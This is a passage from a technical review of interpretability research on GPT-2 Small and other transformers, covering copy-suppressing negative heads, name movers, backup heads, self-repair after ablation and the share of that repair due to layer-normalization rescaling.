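Part of the gap between 76.9% and 45% may arise because the two measures scale differently. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, while the absolute change in loss grows in proportion to it. An account that gets the logits wrong by half of the head's effect would therefore score 75% on the first measure and 50% on the second. By this rough estimate, the two results are compatible, and both suggest that the ablated head's effect on the logits is off by about half the size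 of the real head's effect. Readers could easily take "explains 76.9% of the head's behavior" to mean a closer match than that.

The ablation's results on other heads are a more serious problem. If it isolates copy suppression, it should destroy heads that do something else. McDougall and colleagues applied it to every head in layers 9 to 11, both with and without the rule that keeps only negative contributions. It preserved more of 10.7 than of any other head, but it also preserved more than 50% of many others. Without the rule, an ordinary copying head could score well because it also attends to likely tokens and writes along their unembedding directions. Either way, 10.7's score of 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if other heads scored near zero. The diagonal of 10.7's OV table and the experiments on false statements are better evidence that it suppresses what it attends to.

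The QK restriction is lenient for another reason. The top 5% always includes some tokens, even when the model doesn't predict any of them with any confidence. The ablation keeps the head's real attention weights for these tokens, so it tests whether the head attends to predicted tokens, but not whether it attends to them because they are predicted. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly. When they recomputed its attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding directions, they recovered far less of its effect.

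## What do the negative heads detect in earlier heads' outputs?

Head 10.7 attends mostly to words that the model is already predicting, so its query must contain some information about those predictions. A causal test showed that only part of this information is in the unembedding direction of the predicted word, the direction that raises the word's logit. In their blog post *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say they had long believed this direction was the full answer because they had only run experiments that made it look true. They say the query input is the main thing they don't understand about the head.

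### Do they respond to the name movers at all?

A head can suppress what another head copies without receiving anything from it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studies a small model trained to sort lists, in which one head copies and another suppresses. Both attend to the same tokens, but the suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output. The same could be true in GPT-2 Small if the S-inhibition signal alone makes the negative heads attend to "Mary".

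To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, using the name movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. They then measured how much more each negative head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". The gap averaged only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Only name movers 9.6 and 9.9 can affect 10.7, since 10.0 is in the same layer.

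The S-inhibition heads still wrote to the stream as usual in this experiment, so their signal alone is not enough to make either head strongly prefer "Mary". McDougall and colleagues conclude that the name movers entirely control the negative heads in this task. That is slightly too strong for 10.7, because something else must account for the remaining 0.08. The measure could also miss a weak preference, because the gap between two attention weights shrinks if the head attends less to both names, even if it still favors one.

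Given this result, the link that Cao and colleagues found between S-inhibition head 8.6 and the query of head 11.10 could be real but weak, because they compared 8.6's components with one another, not with the name movers' output. The query components that receive 8.6's signal respond to prepositions and verbs, and they match a key component that responds to names in general. This could explain why 11.10 attends to a name after "gave a drink to", but not why it attends to "Mary" rather than "John". The decomposition may be too coarse to show that, since it also contained no component specific to "Mary" in name mover 9.6.

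To find out which components make 10.7 prefer "Mary", McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between its attention scores for the two names:

$$\Delta s = x^\top W_{QK}\,(k_{\text{Mary}} - k_{\text{John}}).$$

Here $x$ is the head's input at the final "to", and $k_{\text{Mary}}$ and $k_{\text{John}}$ are its inputs at "Mary" and the first "John". Each of these vectors is a sum of component outputs, so the score difference is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query-side component and a key-side component.

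The two largest terms pair name movers 9.9 and 9.6 with the first MLP layer, whose output mainly identifies the token. The ten largest terms all have one of these two name movers on the query side, rather than an S-inhibition head, and in eight of them it is 9.9.

The weights point the same way. McDougall and colleagues took the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and calculated what a name mover would write if it attended to each one. They then calculated how much that output would raise a later head's attention score for each of the 141 names. In matrix form, with $E$ holding the effective embeddings, this is

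$$E^\top W_{OV}^\top\, W_{QK}\, E,$$

where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the name mover and $W_{QK}$ to the later head. If the later head attends to whatever name the name mover has copied, a name's score should be highest when the copied name is the same one.

The median rank of the matching name was 1 out of 141 for both negative heads, with every name mover whose output they can read. No other head in the last two layers had a median better than 27. This calculation uses the name mover's whole output, so it would also pick up a signal that the 10.7 table, which was built from unembedding directions, would miss because it lies in some other direction.

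In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) intervened on groups of heads in various combinations and found that the effects on the model's answer did not simply add up. Of three pairings between groups, the name movers and the negative heads had the interaction that most improved predictions for new combinations. We would expect this if the negative heads respond to the name movers, but the interaction doesn't show what signal they respond to.

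### Two parts of the name movers' output

Let $h$ be what a name mover writes at the final "to", and let $\hat w$ be the unembedding direction of "Mary", scaled to length one. One can split the output into two parts:

$$h = (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w + h_\perp.$$

The first part lies along the unembedding direction and raises the logit of "Mary". The second part, $h_\perp$, is perpendicular to that direction and directly affects that logit only through the normalization factor. In the simplest version of copy suppression, a negative head would respond only to the first part.

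McDougall and colleagues tested both parts by amplifying them. They copied the residual stream just before a negative head, added a scaled version of head 9.9's output to the copy, and computed the negative head's query from it. They left the rest of the model unchanged. They then repeated this with each part of the output on its own.

The more they added, the higher the negative heads' attention scores for "Mary". This was true of the unembedding part alone, and remained true when they froze the normalization factor. So the unembedding direction of "Mary" causally affects where the negative heads attend, but this experiment doesn't show how much of their normal attention depends on it.

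The score breakdown gives an estimate of that for head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues split the contributions of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the same way, and for both heads the perpendicular part was slightly more important than the unembedding part. They are not sure what the perpendicular part represents.

The comparison still partly supports the original idea. The unembedding part occupies only one of 768 dimensions, yet it contributes nearly as much as the perpendicular part, which occupies all the others. This is strong evidence that the head is tuned to the unembedding direction. But an account based only on this direction leaves out about half of what the name movers contribute through the two largest terms. The other large terms in the breakdown also all involve the perpendicular part, although some may cancel out.

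McDougall and colleagues calculate $\Delta s$ by subtracting one name's score from the other's, so whatever contributes to it must help tell "Mary" and "John" apart. The perpendicular part therefore can't carry only the information that a name should come next, because that would raise both scores about equally and cancel out in the subtraction. Since the perpendicular part matches mostly against the first MLP layer's output, it probably carries something about the name itself, in a different form from the unembedding direction.

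The negative heads may detect gender. In the Mary and John sentence, Cao and colleagues found that the most important value component of name mover 9.6 responds to words for women. It feeds output components that raise predictions of women's names and lower those of men's names. An output that favors women's names in general would lie partly outside the unembedding direction of "Mary", and it would distinguish "Mary" from "John". It would not distinguish "Mary" from "Anna", however, and it is only a guess that head 10.7 responds to it.

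### Rebuilding the attention pattern in ordinary text

Outside the Mary and John task, usually no small set of heads writes the prediction, so McDougall and colleagues worked with the whole residual stream. They took the 5% of completions where head 10.7 is most useful and picked the two tokens in each that it attended to most. For each token, they kept only the part of the head's query input along that token's unembedding direction and recalculated the attention, which in many cases fell a lot.

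The reverse test kept only the perpendicular part. If the head attended to some tokens for reasons unrelated to predicting them, the perpendicular part alone should have preserved its attention to those tokens. This rarely happened. Tokens that lost attention in one test also tended to lose it in the other, so the two parts seem to work together.

Part of the loss comes from the softmax, which exaggerates differences between scores. Suppose one token has a score of 4 and each of 20 others has a score of 0. The first token gets $e^4/(e^4+20)$, or about 73% of the attention. If each part of the query supplies half of the score, removing either part lowers the score to 2 and the token's attention to about 27%. A large fall in attention therefore doesn't mean the remaining part contributes little.

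The same problem affects the most direct test of the unembedding account. In this test, McDougall and colleagues rebuilt 10.7's attention pattern from scratch. For each earlier token, they computed the attention score using only the part of the stream along that token's unembedding direction:

$$s_{ij} = (\hat w_j \cdot x_i)\; \hat w_j^\top W_{QK}\, x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream at the current position, $x_j$ is the stream at the earlier token, and $\hat w_j$ is that token's unembedding direction. They left the keys and the OV circuit unchanged, so any error had to come from the simplified query.

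The result recovered only 25% of the head's effect, on the same KL divergence measure that gave 76.9% for copy suppression as a whole. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the logits, so recovering 25% leaves an error about 87% as large as the head's entire effect ($\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$), little better than removing the head.

This is consistent with the 95.2% for the QK restriction, which kept the head's real attention weights. The new test also depended on getting the amount of attention right.

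Ranking the words correctly is not enough to get the amount right, because a negative head does not have to attend to any of them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in GPT-2 Medium that gave only a little attention to the candidate answers and most of the rest to the first token of the prompt. If head 10.7 works similarly, the attention a predicted word receives also depends on how its score compares with the first token's. An error in the word's score can then change how strongly the head suppresses it, even when the word still ranks above every other word.

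The worst failures of the 25% version had a pattern. The real head attended most to a capitalized word nine times as often as the simplified one did. McDougall and colleagues made two changes in response:

- They replaced each token's single unembedding direction with the space spanned by the directions of all its variants, such as plurals and versions with different capitalization.
- They learned a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. The attention score for a token was multiplied by its factor, and the constant was then added.

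With both changes, the simplified query recovered 61% of the head's effect on text that they had not used for fitting.

The 61% probably overstates how much of the signal unembedding directions supply, because the second change adds about 100,000 fitted numbers. A fitted constant can raise the attention to a name whether or not the model is predicting it, so it could stand in for a signal unrelated to predictions. A fitted scaling factor can make up for the missing perpendicular part if the parallel and perpendicular parts rise and fall together, as they seem to. The softmax makes the 25% an underestimate.

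Even after these changes, the KL divergence from the original model was at least 0.1 in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the real head attended most to a capitalized word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their simplified query misses some cases of copy suppression, not that the head is doing a different job. That seems plausible, given how rarely the perpendicular part worked on its own. The pattern also suggests that 10.7 attends to names and other capitalized words more than the strength of the model's predictions for them would explain. Unlike the perpendicular part in the Mary and John task, this extra signal could be the same for every name.

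### What newer methods can add

No work published by late 2026 appears to have identified the perpendicular component, but several newer methods could help.

McDougall and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders but didn't use them in the project. A later paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes features in the late attention layers that strongly raise the logit of a name in the text, with heads 9.9 and 9.6 as the top contributors. These features describe what the name movers write, but not what head 10.7 detects in it. One could, however, remove the unembedding direction from such a feature and test whether the remainder still draws 10.7's attention to the name.

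Another approach starts from the head that receives the signal. Singular value decomposition splits any head's QK matrix into pairs of directions called singular vectors, one for the query and one for the key. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) analyzed 128 versions of the Mary and John task and found that a few of these pairs were usually enough to reconstruct the attention scores of GPT-2's heads. If this holds for 10.7, the important part of the perpendicular component lies in a handful of directions, and researchers would not have to search all 767 dimensions.

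Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, turn this into a procedure for explaining a single act of attention:

1. Choose a head, the position it attends from and the position it attends to.
2. Split the head's input into the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the head's singular vectors. Each resulting piece is a candidate signal from one component in one direction.
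3. Remove the candidates in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention.

A language model then describes each signal from examples of text where the signal is strong. For GPT-2 Small, the descriptions of 63% of 13,406 signals from the Mary and John task passed a test. The test is lenient, since a description only has to fit the strong examples significantly better than random ones.

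Applying this procedure to 10.7's attention to "Mary" would divide the perpendicular component into separate signals, each with a proposed description. These signals might depend on the sentence. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's circuit for the task changes with the order of the names, and that heads receive different signals in the different versions. The attention gaps of 0.08 and 0.0006 come from an average over many sentences, which could hide such differences.

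### How head 11.10 responds to head 10.7

Head 11.10 can read the output of 10.7 as well as that of the name movers. Suppose that the name movers add $a\,\hat w$ to the stream, where $\hat w$ is again the unembedding direction of "Mary", and that 10.7 then adds $-b\,\hat w$. Along this direction, head 11.10 receives only the sum,

$$(a - b)\,\hat w.$$

The more 10.7 suppresses "Mary", the less 11.10 should attend to it. The sum of the name movers' and 10.7's outputs doesn't show whether the name movers wrote little or 10.7 canceled a lot. The perpendicular parts of those outputs might, depending on what they contain.

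McDougall and colleagues measured how the connection from 10.7 to 11.10 affects loss on ordinary text. Mean-ablating all of 10.7's indirect effects raised the loss by 0.0016, but ablating all of them except the connection to 11.10 raised it by only 0.0008. About half of the benefit of 10.7's indirect effects therefore comes from its influence on 11.10.

Their explanation is that cutting the connection causes too much suppression. In "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 would still lower the logit of "love", but head 11.10 would receive a residual stream in which "love" was still a strong prediction, and would lower the logit again by more than usual.

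Surprisingly, keeping or cutting the connection made little difference to the KL divergence. One possible reason is that the extra suppression moves the predictions only slightly but mostly in the wrong direction. The other indirect effects may move them more, but with gains and losses that largely cancel.

The connection also makes complete ablations of 10.7 harder to interpret. Without 10.7's output, 11.10 often attends more to the predicted word and takes over some of the suppression, so the model's final prediction changes by less than 10.7's direct effect would suggest.

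## Why do the negative heads seem to compensate when a name mover is removed?

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that GPT-2 Small could still do the Mary and John task after they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 from its normal 3.56, even though the name movers write most of the answer. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started to promote "Mary".

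Once the name movers are removed, the negative heads lower the logit for "Mary" less. This also raises the logit difference, but unlike the backup heads' change, it doesn't replace the name movers' lost contribution.

### When less suppression looks like repair

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where the two terms are the changes in the final logit and in the ablated head's own direct effect.

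Suppose a name mover adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the name mover, the later head has nothing to respond to, so both contributions go to zero. The logit falls by 0.3 and the name mover's direct effect falls by 1.0, which gives

$$-0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7.$$

By this measure, the model has repaired 70% of the damage, but no component has taken over the name mover's work. The model was getting only 0.3 from the name mover before the removal, and it has lost all of that.

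The apparent repair depends on the later head responding to the name mover. If the later head always subtracted 0.7, removing the name mover would lower the logit by the full 1.0. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only when the earlier output causes the later subtraction, and they call the loss of that subtraction "anti-erasure".

The negative heads meet this condition. McDougall and colleagues found that without the name movers' input, these heads attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John". Any remaining suppression therefore lowers both names' logits by similar amounts and mostly cancels out of the logit difference.

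### How much of the repair comes from the negative heads?

To estimate the negative heads' share, McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers and compared each later head's direct effect on the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of self-repair due to head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum covers everything downstream of the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39%.

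The paper is inconsistent about which heads were ablated. According to the text, all three name movers were, but according to the caption of the results figure, only the two in layer 9 were (9.6 and 9.9). The caption seems more likely to be right, because the method measures heads downstream of the ablated ones, and 10.7 is not downstream of 10.0. If so, 10.0 was still running and could make up some of the loss. Ablating 10.0 too would leave 10.7's output unchanged, but it could change the total and therefore the 39%.

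Reducing suppression can also restore only as much of the logit difference as the negative heads were removing, unless a negative head starts to promote the name. Comparing Wang and colleagues' circuit with and without the two negative heads suggests that they can restore roughly 1.0. If the name movers supply most of a logit difference of 3.56, other components must make up the rest.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these contributions separately in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. They used the identity

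$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. The difference between them is the repair, which consists of released suppression ($R$), changes in all other heads and MLPs ($B$), and a change in the normalization factor ($N$).

When the ten heads that contributed most to the right name were ablated, the model made up 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and the other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51. The suppressing heads had been subtracting only 0.41 before the ablation, so ending their suppression entirely could have restored only slightly more.

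McDougall and colleagues' formula has no term for normalization. If we leave normalization out for GPT-2 XL too, suppression's share there is also 39%. The exact match is probably luck, because the share depends on the number of heads ablated. With twenty or more ablated, the other components supplied at least twice as much as released suppression did, so suppression's share was a third or less.

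### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues chose as backup heads the eight heads with the most direct influence on the answer after the ablation. Four had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses, in this case the second "John".

At least two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be compensating for a removed name mover. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so no name mover's output can reach them. They qualified because heads were selected by their influence after the ablation, not by how much that influence had grown.

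The backup heads in later layers respond to the name movers in the opposite way to the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights that backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover copies it. Without the name movers, the backup heads therefore attend more to "Mary" and, because they copy what they attend to, raise its logit.

Backup heads also seem to respond mostly to a different part of the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues took the changes that ablation causes in the output of the name movers and 10.7, and inserted them into the later heads' queries. Leaving out the part along the unembedding direction of "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads. In another test, amplifying that part of 9.9's output alone did not steadily reduce their attention to "Mary", though it should have if that part were what holds them back.

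Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. The heads also start copying names in the Mary and John task if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. This suggests that the residual stream already contains the information they need at that point, and that something written to it afterwards suppresses the copying. The name movers' output is the obvious candidate, but the experiment also removes everything else that the layers in between write.

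Gupta and colleagues tested the direct connection in Pythia, a family of open models. They removed the output of the name-copying heads from the input of selected backup heads, while every other component still received it. If that output directly inhibited the backup heads, removing it should have made them promote the right name more. Their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, although it had risen when the experimenters ablated the copying heads completely. The suppressing heads, however, suppressed less when they lost this direct input.

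In Pythia, backup heads seem to respond to the copying heads mainly through other components. GPT-2 Small may work differently, or the direct connection in its weights may matter less in practice than the calculation suggests.

### The Hydra effect

Apparent repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. McGrath and colleagues studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. They named the apparent repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace lost ones.

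They used two toy functions to explain how an ablation can leave the output unchanged. Let $u$ be the input, and let an early component produce $x$, which normally equals $u$. A later component adds $f$, so the output is

$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

Suppose an early component writes $x$, a later component responds with $f$, and the output is $x + f$. Ablating the early component sets $x$ to zero. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always zero. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 if $x = u$ and $u$ if $x = 0$, so the output is always $u$. The ablation has no total effect in either case, but under erasure, which copy suppression partially performs, the early component never contributed anything to the output.

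The self-repair function appears to need a component that detects when $x$ has the wrong value. But a simpler function gives the same output:

$$f(x,u) = u - x.$$

A backup head could approximate this if it received the same signal to copy "Mary" as the name movers did, and if their output reduced its attention to her name. It would then take over when the name movers were ablated, without the model having to detect a failure.

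When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 of Chinchilla 7B on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more and most other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The model showed both kinds of compensation even though its training did not use dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backup behavior.

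Across all prompts, compensation restored about 70% of the loss at middle layers. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between the ablated attention layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance.

The components that compensated varied with the depth of the ablation. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers mattered more than changes in MLP layers. By layer 22, MLP layers were the better predictor, and at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of the response. So where compensation was most predictable, it was mostly reduced erasure, and few new heads were increasing their contributions. The attention layers' share may also include some reduced suppression, because McGrath and colleagues measured whole layers, and a layer's contribution rises when one of its heads suppresses less.

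### Weakening the name movers by degrees

An ordinary ablation compares two states of a model, so it can't show whether later heads respond gradually or switch on when something is missing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests this with pairs of sentences in which the two names trade places. The experiment moves the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$), through the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), to their values on the partner sentence ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, it measures how much a later head contributes to the logit difference, and fits a straight line:

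$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

Seven of the ten heads tested in the last two layers, including five backup heads, contributed linearly more as the name movers' signal weakened. If a head switched on only when the signal was weak enough, its contribution would instead stay flat until that point and then rise.

Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at $-0.89$. The next steepest was $-0.13$, for backup head 11.2, and the other nine slopes add up to less than half of 10.7's. This suggests a larger role for 10.7 than the 39% does, but the two figures are hard to compare. The slopes include effects through later components, and the experiment gradually replaces one name with the other instead of just removing it.

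Head 11.10 was an exception, with a curved response. Much of what it receives from the name movers comes through 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When the experimenters moved 10.7's output along with the name movers' outputs, 11.10 also followed a straight line, nearly four times as steep.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that self-repair releases existing opposition. That fits the negative heads well. For backup heads, the slopes are good evidence against a switch, but they don't rule out that these heads replace what was lost. For example, the toy functions $-x$ and $u - x$ have the same slope in $x$ and differ only by the constant $u$. When the name movers fail, a head that follows $-x$ stops subtracting, while one that follows $u - x$ supplies the missing answer.

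This method also shows that standard ablations are less uniform than they look. Mean ablation puts a typical sentence close to the midpoint between the two sentences' normal values. But for head 9.6, the ablated value fell outside the range between them in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9. Some of the variation in measured self-repair may therefore come from the ablation itself.

### Ordinary text and the neurons that erase

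Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside specially designed tasks. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens of its training text, and did similar experiments on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it rarely compensated fully for the ablated head.

Self-repair also varies a lot around these averages. For the same head, it was almost absent on some tokens and larger than the head's direct effect on others, where the model did better without the head. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M showed no clear relationship between its direct effect on a token and how much worse the model did without it. It is therefore hard to predict from a head's direct effect alone what removing it will do on a given token.

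Some of the repair comes from individual neurons in the MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M and, for each token they examined, found the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as copy-suppressing heads do.

A few neurons can compensate substantially for a removed head. On more than 40% of the tokens where head 30.8 of Llama-7B had its largest direct effects, one neuron out of the 11,008 in the layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's effect. But different neurons compensate on different texts. For head 10.11, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

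Picking the top neuron after each ablation probably exaggerates its importance. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly, in ways that mostly cancel out. When thousands of neurons change in both directions, a few will always appear to account for much of the repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* avoids this problem by choosing what to measure before ablating anything. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it used the weights to pick out neurons and other small components that raise or lower words such as "true" and "false". It then weakened the one or two neurons that contributed most when the model judged whether a statement was true. Of 81 downstream components, 52 reliably moved against the weakened signal and 16 moved with it. This supports the idea that many components routinely oppose earlier ones, but the ratio may not hold for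 other components or tasks.

### Blocking the compensation

Adding up changes in direct effects shows which components responded, but not how much the model depends on those responses. Gupta and colleagues tested this by ablating name-copying heads in six Pythia models and then holding other heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't compensate. They aimed to remove a similar amount from each model. Without any blocking, the losses and repairs were as follows, in logits:

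| Model size | Removed | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalization | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

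A negative loss means that the ablation increased the logit difference. The three smallest models compensated for all of the damage, while the two largest compensated for about a third.

The backup heads in the largest model were more active than the table suggests. The net contribution of its other heads rose by only 0.07, but holding 34 selected backup heads at their normal outputs increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' responses partly cancel others', though they didn't test this.

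The 1B model shows how backup and suppression can hide each other. Its suppressing heads contributed to the repair, although the table suggests they played no part. When the experimenters blocked the main backup head, the logit difference fell by only 0.10. When they also blocked the suppressing heads' response, it fell by a further 0.94, and the model lost about as much as the ablation had removed.

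This is probably because the backup head normally restores the right name before the suppressing heads act, so they suppress it as usual. With the backup head blocked, there is less to suppress, and the suppressing heads make up most of the difference by suppressing less. Suppression's share of the repair therefore depends on whether other heads can also compensate. The 39% in GPT-2 Small is the negative heads' share in one experiment, and it could change if some of the backup heads were blocked.

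## How much of the apparent compensation comes from layer normalization?

Part of the apparent compensation for an ablated head comes from the final layer normalization, without any response from other heads or neurons. If the ablation shortens the final residual stream, the normalization divides by a smaller factor, so every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of the repair, but found that this rescaling accounts for a noticeable part of it.

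### A formula for the rescaling

The simplest case is a head with nothing after it that could respond. Ablating it changes the final stream only by the change in its own output. Let $r$ be the final stream, $\Delta h$ the change in the head's output, and $w$ the unembedding direction of the correct token. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the normalization factors before and after the ablation. Leaving out constants, the original logit is

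$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot r}{S}.$$

After the ablation, the stream is $r + \Delta h$ and the factor is $S'$, so the new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w \cdot r}{S} + \frac{w \cdot \Delta h}{S}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the original logit. The other is the change in the head's direct effect, $\Delta\text{DE}$, because Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the original factor. Subtracting the original logit from both sides gives their formula:

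$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, which simplifies to

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}).$$

Rescaling therefore adds a fixed percentage of the logit left after the ablation. That remainder comes from other components, so the amount added depends little on the ablated head's contribution.

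Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head's direct effect on it is 1.0, and the ablation removes all of that effect. With the old normalization factor, the logit would fall to 11. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the new logit is $11 \times 1.02 = 11.22$. The logit has fallen by 0.78 instead of 1.0, so 0.22 counts as repaired even though no later component has changed its output.

Because the formula multiplies the logit itself, its result depends on where zero is, so Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit first.

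### One logit or the difference between two

The same ablation looks much less repaired if one measures the difference between two logits. GPT-2 Small's mean logit difference on the Mary and John sentences is 3.56. If, as before, removing a head subtracts 1.0 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the difference falls to 2.56 and rescaling raises it to 2.61, a repair of only about 0.05.

Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" has a logit of 8.44. The ablation lowers "Mary" to 11. Rescaling then raises "Mary" to 11.22, but it also raises "John" to 8.61, so the difference between the two logits grows by only 0.05.

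A single centered logit is also a difference, between the token's logit and the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Most tokens in the vocabulary make no sense in the context, so much of the 0.22 is a gain over tokens the model was never likely to choose.

Rescaling sharpens the probabilities in favor of whichever token leads. If an ablation leaves the model preferring "John", a ratio above 1 widens John's lead. Calling this "repair" is misleading, because rescaling does not specifically favor the right answer.

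Rescaling can still matter when two tokens' logits are far apart. Rushing and Nanda point out that a gap of 10 logits is possible, and a ratio of 1.02 would change that gap by 0.2. In many models, a head's direct effect counts as large when it is above 1, so a change of 0.2 is sizeable by comparison. On the Mary and John task, the typical gap is about a third as wide, so the same ratio changes it by about a third as much.

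### Why removing a head usually shortens the stream

Write the final stream as $r = q + h$, where $h$ is the output of the head and $q$ is everything else. Zero ablation leaves only $q$, and the squared lengths differ by

$$|r|^2 - |q|^2 = 2\,q\cdot h + |h|^2.$$

The stream gets shorter whenever this is positive, which happens if the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest or is perpendicular to it. The stream gets longer only if the head's output opposes the rest strongly enough for the first term to outweigh the second.

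For example, if the stream has length 100 and the head's output has length 10, removing an output perpendicular to the rest of the stream shortens the stream by 0.5%. If the output has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the rest, removing it shortens the stream by 2%, which gives the ratio of 1.02 used above.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that different components' outputs often agree. The agreement should be strongest on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, because there the head strongly predicts the correct token and other components probably do too.

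The amount of shrinkage also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation puts nothing back. Mean ablation puts back the head's average output, which tends to be shorter than a typical output because the parts that vary between texts partly cancel out. Resample ablation puts back a vector of roughly normal length, so the stream shrinks only if the original output was more aligned with the rest of the stream than the replacement is.

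By the same reasoning, ablating a negative head could lengthen the stream, because the head writes against a word the rest of the model predicts. The ratio would then be below 1, so rescaling would shrink the logits slightly. The logit of "Mary" would rise by a little less than the head had been subtracting.

### How often the factor shrinks

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on a million tokens of its training text. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. One would expect this order from the geometry. They picked this head because it shows the effect well, so other heads may show it less consistently.

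They also report that ablating a head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%. If the logit were 12 and the lost direct effect were 1.0, the resulting rescaling would restore 0.58, more than half of the loss. The choice of ablation method matters more for some heads than others. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the factor more than the alternatives did for head 11.3, but all three methods had similar effects for another head in the same layer. That head may be negative head 11.10, as labeled in the figure's caption, or 11.11, as written in the text.

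The cleanest evidence comes from the last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. Any self-repair after ablating such a head must therefore come from normalization. (This doesn't hold in GPT-2, where the last MLP comes after the last heads.) Rushing and Nanda ablated one of these last-layer Pythia heads and found clear self-repair. Under zero ablation, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been promoting that token.

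This can happen because the rescaling in the formula adds a percentage of the remaining logit, which can be more than the head was contributing. With a logit of 12 and a ratio of 1.02, this is the case for any head whose direct effect is below about 0.24.

Whether rescaling counts as repair depends on how one defines the direct effect, a choice that doesn't change the model's behavior. Measures of self-repair compare a total effect, which uses the normalization factor after ablation, with a direct effect that uses the factor before ablation. For a head with nothing after it, the exact direct effect that Baroni and colleagues calculated equals the total effect of zero ablation, so rescaling doesn't count as repair under their definition.

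### The 30% estimate

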